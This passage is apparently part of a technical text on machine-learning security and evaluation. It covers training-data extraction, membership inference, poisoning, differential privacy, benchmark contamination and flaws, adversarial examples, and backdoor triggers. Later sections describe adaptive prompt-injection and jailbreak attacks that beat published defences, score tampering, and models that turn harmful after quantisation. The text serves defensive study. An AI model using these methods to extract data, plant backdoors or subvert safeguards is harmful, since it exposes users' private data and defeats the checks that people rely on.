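Researchers disagree about how well attacks can detect whether a document was in a model's training data, partly because many early tests compared training documents from before the model's cut-off date with other documents from after it. Newer documents differ in topic and wording, so an attack could tell the two groups apart without detecting membership in the training data. On several of these tests, simple classifiers that never queried the model beat the published attacks.

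Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided the flaw by splitting one dataset at random. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to make the attack as strong as they could. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member (0.5 is chance). For models trained on each example once, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. When they trained one small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

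Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an even more controlled experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin for each pair to decide which document went into the training data. The institute's released model had been trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements, so it served as a nearly perfect reference that no real attacker would have.

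For new documents that the model saw once, the AUC was 0.767, but the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was only 3.8%. Without a reference model, no attack raised that rate above 1.6%. If one in 500 checked documents came from the training data, more than 99% of the flags would be wrong, even with the ideal reference model.

Other results from the same experiment are less reassuring:

- With one, two, four and eight copies of a document, the true-positive rate was 6%, 14%, 41% and 79%. These figures are rough because each rests on only about 100 pairs.
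- For short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, it was 52% when the attacker set a separate threshold for each type of document.
- To detect that somebody had trained on a whole collection, 13 matched pairs were enough in about 80% of trials.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what a test has to detect. A test can often show that a developer used a collection, or a document with many copies, but it usually cannot detect one long document that appeared once in the training data. Even a claim about a collection needs comparison documents from the same field. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on scientific papers, it also assigned higher probability to similar papers they had left out. This effect was larger than the effect of including a paper.

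Both studies tested models with up to about a billion weights, so they did not cover the largest commercial models. They also looked at pretraining rather than fine-tuning, which usually makes several passes over far less data. The results for repeated training suggest that this makes membership easier to infer.

### Extraction

Extraction means getting the model to output its training data. In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly.

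A good model may complete a shorter passage correctly by guessing, without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2 32B complete 10-token passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced passages it had never seen about 24% as often as passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably predictions rather than memorized text. The researchers argue that any claim of extraction needs a comparison with unseen passages.

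#### From web text to whole books

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes early attacks that extracted hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some rare and sensitive. In 2023, researchers also extracted training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered almost word for word in their best run with each model.

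| Model | Share of the book recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a fair ranking. Most of the attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Newer models have replaced all four, and these figures may not apply to the newer ones. A famous book is also an unusual case, because passages from it probably appear many times in web text, whereas a private email may appear once.

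#### Personal details in fine-tuning data

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested a situation closer to the writing assistant's. Noor, Lyu and Jiang fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each address or number and could only query the model.

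With ten copies, the attacker recovered 88% of the values from Gemma 2 2B, 64% from Llama 3.2 1B and almost none from Gemma 3 1B. With 50 copies, the attacker recovered 62% from Gemma 3 1B. A separate check on Gemma 2 2B used the same 50 values at every level of repetition. Recovery rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten, so the repetition caused the increase. The setting favoured the attacker, because part of the training taught the models to output personal details.

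Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 real German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared only in the inputs, never in the plans the models were trained to write. Given the text before a name and the name's first letter, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B completed 91 names correctly, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. But the correct completions included only 15 different names both before and after fine-tuning, so some may have been guesses at common names.

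In that study, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. For example, the model did not easily memorise names in page headers, which were frequent but irrelevant to the follow-up plan. Removing duplicates is sensible, but the remaining details may still leak.

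A weak result on a membership inference test does not show that a model's training data is safe from extraction. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could tell that an example was in the training data and how easily an attacker could extract it. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, the best membership score ranked an extracted value above an unextracted one only 69% of the time. An operator who wants to know whether a model reveals phone numbers has to try to extract them.

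### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

Data poisoning can also make honest participants' records easier to infer. Tramèr and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10. To test whether a known image was in someone else's training data, the attacker adds several copies of it to the training data, all with the same wrong label.

Mislabelled copies of an image make the correctly labelled original an outlier. If the original is in the training set, it counteracts those copies and has a large effect on the network's answer. Adding correctly labelled copies would not help, because the network would then recognise the image whether or not the original was there.

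For one picture of a ship, the network's confidence in the label "ship" was at least 99.98% whether or not the picture was in the training set. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies of the picture to the training set, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was also there, and at most 2.4% if it was not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the original was in the training set.

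Across 250 images, eight mislabelled copies of each image raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The rate rose most for images that had been hardest to infer. For the safest 5%, four copies of each raised it from 0.1% to 43%, so being inconspicuous no longer gave a record much protection.

The same idea worked on a language model. Adding 64 sentences to its training text cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

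An attacker who supplies half the data can also target everyone else's data at once. In a test of this attack, the true-positive rate for the other party's images rose from 9% to 16%. A participant in shared training could do this even if cryptography hid everyone's data. Analysts who check the labels at the gateway would make the attack harder.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. A training algorithm $M$ has this property if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $E$ of possible models,

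$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The probabilities come from the randomness in training.

Let $D$ contain the record that an attacker is asking about and let $D'$ lack it. Let $E$ be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

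$$\text{true-positive rate}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, negligible $\delta$ and 1% false positives, the attacker gets at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, true positives. With $\varepsilon=8$, the limit is 2,981 × 1%, which is far above 100% and therefore rules nothing out. (Swapping $D$ and $D'$ in the definition gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful.)

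The same $\varepsilon$ can still protect a secret that is hard to guess. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that the limit on extraction depends on how well the attacker could have guessed without the model. A single guess at a random six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. With $\varepsilon=8$, the model can raise that chance to at most 0.3%. If the secret is one of ten salary bands, the attacker starts with a 10% chance and the guarantee is again useless.

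The guarantee covers one record at a time, so duplicates weaken it. The simple rule is to multiply $\varepsilon$ by the number of copies. Three copies at $\varepsilon=1$ raise the limit in the membership example from 2.7% to about 20%.

To train with differential privacy, engineers usually clip each example's gradient and add random noise at every step. Clipping without noise is unreliable. In tests by Noor and colleagues, it delayed extraction for some models, but the attacker still recovered every value that appeared 50 times in Llama 3.2 1B's training data. With noise and $\varepsilon=5$, the attacker recovered none of the values in 9,600 attempts across the four models. For a value with 50 copies, however, the simple rule gives an $\varepsilon$ of 250, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee, so the protection observed in these tests might not hold against a better attack.

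#### What it costs in accuracy

The noise also hides useful patterns. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a language model with 1 billion weights from scratch at $\varepsilon\le 2$, and described it as the largest open model trained this way. They then compared it with two models trained without differential privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
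| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the right continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that the private model is roughly five years behind non-private models. Gemma 3's newer design and training method may account for some of the gap between it and the private model. They detected no memorisation by the private model in about a million training samples, but found some in every earlier Gemma model they tested. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, and some documents appeared up to seven times, so the protection for a repeated document is weaker than $\varepsilon\le 2$.

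Fine-tuning with differential privacy can also sharply reduce accuracy. At $\varepsilon=5$, Noor and colleagues found that accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2 2B. The loss depends heavily on the model. The researchers used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data with and without privacy, so tuning these separately might reduce the loss.

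Starting from a base model trained with differential privacy does not protect the data that a company adds later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, an attacker recovered 46% of the values that appeared 50 times.

### One model for many customers

The writing assistant meets several of the conditions that make leaks likely. Its training set is small, and engineers may train the model on it several times. A phone number in an email signature appears in every message its owner sends, usually after the same name and job title. Another customer who knows the name and title can type them and see what the assistant adds, much as the attacker did in the tests by Noor and colleagues.

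The company's email database can check who is asking before it returns a message. The weights offer no such control, because fine-tuning combines all the customers' data in one set of numbers that every customer queries. The company could filter the assistant's answers for exact copies of customer data, but the memorised text would remain in the weights.

If a customer leaves and asks for its data back, deleting its emails from the database does not change the model trained on them. Developers have tried to make models forget specific text without retraining them from scratch, but Che and colleagues cite cases in which the text came back after a little further training on loosely related public data.

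Differential privacy applied to each email separately would not be enough, since one customer may have thousands of emails with the same signature. The company would have to treat everything from one customer as a single record, so that $D$ and $D'$ differ by a whole customer. With only a few hundred customers, this would probably require so much noise that the assistant would learn little from their mail. Training a separate adapter for each customer would keep one customer's data out of the answers given to another, provided the host system always loads the right adapter. Employees of the same customer could still extract one another's details.

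## What a passed test does and does not show

Suppose the gateway's company draws 3,000 attachments at random from its customers' mail, has analysts check the network's decision on each one, and finds no mistakes. The network may still make some. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent tests without an error is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

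If a network makes no mistakes in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such runs of 3,000 tests would turn up at least one mistake. But a gateway with an error rate of 0.1% that handles a million files a day would make 1,000 mistakes daily. To lower the bound to one mistake a day, analysts would have to test three million files without finding a mistake.

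The upper bound is much higher for malware alone. If 1% of the mail is malicious, the sample contains only about 30 malicious files, and catching all 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate. A million files would include 10,000 malicious ones, so the network could deliver 950 of them every day, and these could make up nearly all of the 1,000 mistakes.

Repeated attempts to pass the test weaken the result further, even if nobody means to deceive. Suppose engineers try ten versions of the network, each with a true error rate of 0.1%, and test each on a fresh sample of 3,000 files. Each version has a 5% chance of making no errors, so the chance that at least one makes none is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If the company installs that version and keeps only its test report, the report will look like strong evidence.

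### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The 0.1% bound limits the error rate on ordinary mail, assuming that future files arrive at random in the same mix as the sample. A malware author who finds one file that the network wrongly delivers can send it to every customer, and the error rate on the attacker's mail is then 100%. The bound does not measure how hard it is to find such a file deliberately.

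A backdoor is the extreme case, because its trigger leaves ordinary inputs alone. Suppose the trigger is four particular bytes at a fixed place in the file. Four bytes are 32 bits, so one in $2^{32}$ random inputs, or about 4.3 billion, contains the trigger. The chance that a million random tests include it is

$$1-\big(1-2^{-32}\big)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^{32}}\approx 0.02\%$$

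To have a 95% chance of finding a four-byte trigger by random search, a tester would need about 13 billion tests, or five months at a thousand tests per second. An eight-byte trigger such as "heron-41" would take about 1.7 billion years at the same speed. The attacker knows the trigger and needs only one file. Testers can do better than random search only if they have some idea of what the trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for small patches.

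### Mistakes in the test set

The example so far assumes that the analysts made no errors. Suppose instead that they mislabelled 1% of the 10,000 attachments in the original test set. A perfect network's answers would differ from 100 of the labels, and it would score 99.0%, below the gateway's 99.25%. The gateway's answers differed from only 75 labels, so its network must have repeated at least 25 of the analysts' mistakes. It could have learned them from the training set if the same analysts labelled it.

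Near-duplicate files also raise the score. Malware authors release many slightly different copies of the same program, and if the company splits its collection at random, some copies land in the training set and others in the test set. The network blocked 970 of the 1,000 malicious test files. If 400 of the 1,000 were near-copies of training files and it blocked all 400, it blocked only 570 of the other 600. It would then have missed 5% of the malware that was new to it, rather than the 3% implied by the overall score.

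Copies within the test set also make the sample smaller than it looks. If 3,000 files are ten nearly identical versions each of 300 programs, and the network treats every version of a program alike, the company has run only 300 independent tests, and the upper bound is 1%. Engineers can avoid both problems by putting all versions of a program on the same side of the split, if they can recognise the versions.

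#### Two coding tests

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training set, is hard to avoid when the test and the training set both come from the public web. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and writes a change to the code. It passes if the changed code passes hidden tests, most of which the projects' own developers wrote. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidate problems, after three experts had independently reviewed each one, and AI companies widely used it to compare their models.

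OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, which one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the hidden tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, and so rejected working solutions that used another name.
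- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model often failed them, and tests that reject correct answers cause such failures, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set of 500. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. If all 82 were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, no model could honestly have scored more than 83.6%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%.

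Some models did have inside knowledge. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

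To see how far the contamination went, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced the developers' original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so OpenAI used a separate model to check that it had not revealed too much. The results are good evidence that all three had trained on some of the problems, but they do not show how many points the models gained from it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests itself, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

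OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that one too. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the problems for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each problem, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, because neither group examined the 445 problems that the filter had passed.

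By the engineers' count, 482 of the problems were not known to be broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the whole set, or 587 problems, so at least 105 of its passes were on problems the engineers considered broken. Some of these passes may have been undeserved. For 9.4% of the whole set, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

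Coding tests can create security risks by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones. OpenAI uses coding scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and a test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. When the question is whether a model could break into computers, underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it. Tests that check too little can pass faulty code, which is a risk to anyone who installs code because it passed.

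#### A mathematics test

Keeping the questions private reduces contamination but does not make the answers right. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, with more than 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

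The hardest group had 50 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. If the expected answers to all 19 were wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%.

The jump from 5% to 42% probably has several causes. The set grew after 2024, and the two reviews may not have counted the same things as errors. An estimate of how many errors a test contains also depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for them. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer in 2024 could easily have missed a mistake that a capable model caught in 2026.

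Private test questions may still be available to the company whose model is being tested. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI trained on the problems, though its access does not show that it did.

### When real use differs from the test

Even a test set with no errors describes only the conditions under which somebody collected it. The simplest difference is in the mix of files. A tenth of the gateway's test files were malicious, compared with a hundredth of its real mail. With the same error rates in both places:

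| | Test set | One day's mail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Malicious files blocked | 970 | 485 |
| Safe files blocked | 45 | about 248 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.25% | 99.5% |
| Share of blocked files that are malicious | 96% | 66% |

Accuracy goes up slightly, but a third of the files in quarantine are now harmless. An administrator who expected one in 25 to be harmless may stop trusting the gateway and release files without checking them.

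Error rates can also change when real inputs differ from the test data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Suppose a large customer starts sending encrypted PDFs, which make up 2% of the mail and none of the test set, and the network gets half of them wrong. That adds 500 mistakes a day to the existing 263 or so, even though the network hasn't changed and no attacker is involved. The test score stays the same because it was measured on the old files.

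The gateway could in principle detect unfamiliar files and send them to a person. Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result for this kind of detection when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. They also note that an attacker's input may come from the same distribution as the training data, in which case it would not look unfamiliar.

#### Equal scores, different networks

Two networks with the same test score can react very differently to such a change. Suppose nearly all the malicious files in the company's collection contain a macro and also have unusually random bytes. Gradient descent can lower the loss by making a network rely on either sign. Network A relies on macros and network B on random bytes, perhaps only because they started from different random weights. Both block 970 of the 1,000 malicious test files.

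Then some malware authors stop using macros. If 200 of the day's 500 malicious files contain no macros, network A delivers all 200, plus about nine of the other 300. Network B still delivers about 15 of the 500. Testing more files of the old kind, however many, would not have revealed this difference. The company would have needed to test files that had one of the two signs but not the other.

Equal scores can also result from mistakes that harm different people. The 45 safe files that the gateway blocked could belong to 45 customers, or they could all be invoices from one supplier, whose business would stop.

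### Adversarial examples

An attacker can search for failures much faster than a random tester by using the network's own slopes. Training moves the weights to reduce the loss. To make an adversarial example, the attacker holds the weights still and moves the input to increase the loss. The best-known one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, is

$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

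Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the altered input. The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ measures how fast the loss rises as each number in the input increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any one number can change.

Suppose a simplified gateway network has 100 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total to a score. A malicious file has a total of 2.94, which gives a score of 0.95. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the attacker moves every input by 0.3 in whichever direction lowers the total. Each move lowers the total by only 0.03, but all 100 together lower it by 3. The total becomes −0.06, the score drops to 0.49, and the gateway delivers the file.

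Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides the direction of each move, the total typically changes by about 0.3, and the score stays near 0.95. Nearly all of the 100 tosses would have to favour the attacker for the file to get through. A tester who tried a million random variations would almost certainly find none that worked, and might correctly report that the network tolerates noise very well, even though an attacker would still need only one step to get the file through.

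An attacker needs the network's weights to use the formula. Without them, the attacker can estimate the slopes by sending queries to the network, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute network and attack that, because an input that fools one network often fools another. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by studying a substitute they had trained.

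Malicious files are harder to alter than pictures because the altered file must still open and do harm. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack methods that respect these limits, and note that methods designed for images often produce impossible files when applied directly to security data. Real attackers may not need any of these methods. In one study cited by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers looked at 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

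### Defences that look strong because the attack was weak

A developer who wants to show that a defence works attacks it and counts how often the attack fails. The count depends on the attack as well as the defence. Suppose the gateway rounds every input to the nearest tenth before scoring it. A tiny change to an input then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the slope is zero, the formula gives no direction to move in, and the attack fails on every file. But a change of 0.3 still alters the rounded input. An attacker who ignores the rounding when calculating the slopes recovers the original directions and gets the same file through.

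Many image researchers made this mistake. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke several published defences that worked by hiding or distorting the gradient. They replaced the step that interfered with the gradient with a smooth approximation when calculating it. Carlini and other researchers later got past 13 more defences with adaptive attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training and randomised smoothing among the resilient defences. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them with their correct labels. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer, which yields a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter that answer. Both defences usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

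#### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face similar attacks through text. In a jailbreak, users try to get past the developer's restrictions. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's interests.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against these attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a general attack program not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, mainly with programs that revised an attack after seeing the model's response. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

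In one study, an automated search for attacks succeeded on 69% of a selected set of cases, while the human participants together succeeded on all of them. A failed attack by a program is therefore weak evidence that a person would fail. The comparison favours the humans, though, because hundreds of people tried and only one had to succeed.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. They did not measure the minimum resources needed to break them. They accept that detectors can still stop careless attackers, but a claimed attack success rate near zero would have badly misled the gateway's owners about the risk from a determined attacker.

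#### What later tests found

Researchers have since made similar comparisons, partly on the same defences, with less dramatic results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured existing defences on a small model before proposing its own. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a set of fixed rules outside the model that limit which actions the model may take. The table gives attack success rates.

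| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking or repeating the trusted instructions (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks (MetaSecAlign, Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| Average of several defences on a small model (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*) | 21.7% | 41.8% |
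| Progent's rules (Narisetty and colleagues) | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different models and attackers. Progent's result is encouraging because an attacker who has fooled the model still has to find a harmful action that the rules allow. But Narisetty and colleagues tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, on a fairly weak model, and they call the result a single small data point.

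*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports using checks outside the model. Its researchers ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine arrangements meant to protect secrets. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The zero-failure formula cannot be used here to conclude that at most 0.02% of attacks would succeed, because the attacks were not a random sample. Each built on earlier ones by the same program, and another attacker might start from an idea that this program never tried.

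A test result also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in tests of prompt injection against coding agents. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. Even so, a developer who published only the first figure would understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

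A good result can also go out of date. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, then built an attacker out of many AI agents that shared notes on what had worked. It tried to make each model use a tool unrelated to the user's request, and it succeeded against models that had looked robust in the contest. All the models resisted less well when the attacking agents were more capable, so an unchanged defence may do worse next year.

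The actions in that test were mostly harmless, so a model that was tricked into taking them might still have refused harmful ones. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. They note that most researchers do not release their adaptive attack programs for fear of misuse, so a customer who buys a model has few ways to repeat the developer's tests.

Sometimes an adaptive attack fails because it never finds a first success to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tried an attack program that improves by trial and error. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it could not tell better attempts from worse ones. The paper excludes these runs from its results rather than reporting a success rate of zero, on the grounds that a failed search is not evidence of robustness.

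## Tampering with tests and scores

A tester who wants the gateway approved can raise its score without changing the network. In the original test, the network missed 30 of the 1,000 malicious files. If the tester deletes 20 of those 30 from the test set, the miss rate falls from 3% to 1%, and the company expects 5 malicious files a day to get through instead of 15. Overall accuracy rises only from 99.25% to 99.45%, which is unlikely to make anyone suspicious.

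The company can expose later deletions by recording a hash of the test set before anyone uses it. But a hash does not help if the test set was already corrupt. Suppose an insider adds malicious files containing "heron-41" to the company's collection, labeled safe, until they make up 1% of the total. If the engineers split the collection at random, about 100 of these files end up among the 10,000 test files. A backdoored network delivers all 100, which the scoring program counts as correct, and scores about 99.3%. A network without the backdoor blocks nearly all of them and scores about 98.3%. An engineer who compared the scores would install the backdoored network. To avoid this, the company needs test files from a source that the suppliers of its training data can't reach, and different analysts to label them.

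### Training on the test

An engineer can also raise a model's score without changing the test set, by training the model on it. Suppose a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly. If 50 random questions leak into its training data by accident and it memorises the answers, its expected score rises to (50 + 0.7 × 450) / 500 = 73%. Someone who does this on purpose can choose 50 questions that the model got wrong, which raises the score to (350 + 50) / 500 = 80%.

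Training on questions that resemble the test can also raise a model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena, which runs the site, objected that a language model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much from the votes of real users. That is a fair objection, but the model's ArenaHard score still more than doubled with little benefit on other tasks.

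Keeping the questions secret makes both kinds of training harder. However, a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question the tester sends. Singh and colleagues point out that such developers can collect all the Arena prompts put to their models. A question may therefore stay secret only until it is first used, unless the tester runs the model on its own machines. Secrecy also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on the risks of private evaluation, uses that term for testing by any organisation that hides some or all of its process. Readers then have to trust that organisation to have chosen fair questions and marked the answers correctly.

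### When the tested model is not the one in use

The gateway's engineers might test one model file and install another. They might fine-tune the network again after the test, or compress it to save memory, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

Compression can change a model's behaviour in ways that a general quality test misses. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and numerical format. In nine of them, answer quality stayed about the same or improved, but the model refused harmful requests less often, by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a model with about a billion weights, whose quality score rose by eight points. None of the nine used the mildest formats. The results rely on other language models to judge the answers, and they may not hold for models larger than the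 biggest ones tested, which had about 7 billion weights. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also found that compression generally made models less safe, but sometimes made them safer.

An attacker can exploit this gap. Kadadekar describes work by Egashira and colleagues showing that a model can behave well at full precision but harmfully once somebody compresses it.

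A hash of the tested model file prevents accidental mix-ups and most deliberate swaps. If the gateway checks the hash whenever it loads the file, it will refuse a version that anyone has compressed, retrained or replaced since the test. A company that wants to use a compressed version then has to test that version, which it should do anyway.

#### Models on somebody else's servers

A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot hash its file to check which model it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider could advertise one model and serve a smaller, compressed or fine-tuned one, to save money or because its servers were busy. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model, so the customer's test would measure a different model from the one that answers their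 other questions.

Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was the one available to the public. They cite Meta's Llama 4 as an example.

Researchers who buy access to a model through resellers may also be testing the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and examined three of the resellers in detail. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

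A low score could come from a faulty connection rather than a swapped model, so the researchers compared each service's answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models. Of 24 services sold under a model's name, 11 failed this identity check. The researchers treat a match with a different model as supporting evidence of a swap rather than proof. A service that passes could still switch models later.

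*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a more sensitive check for models whose weights are public. The customer runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the provider:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

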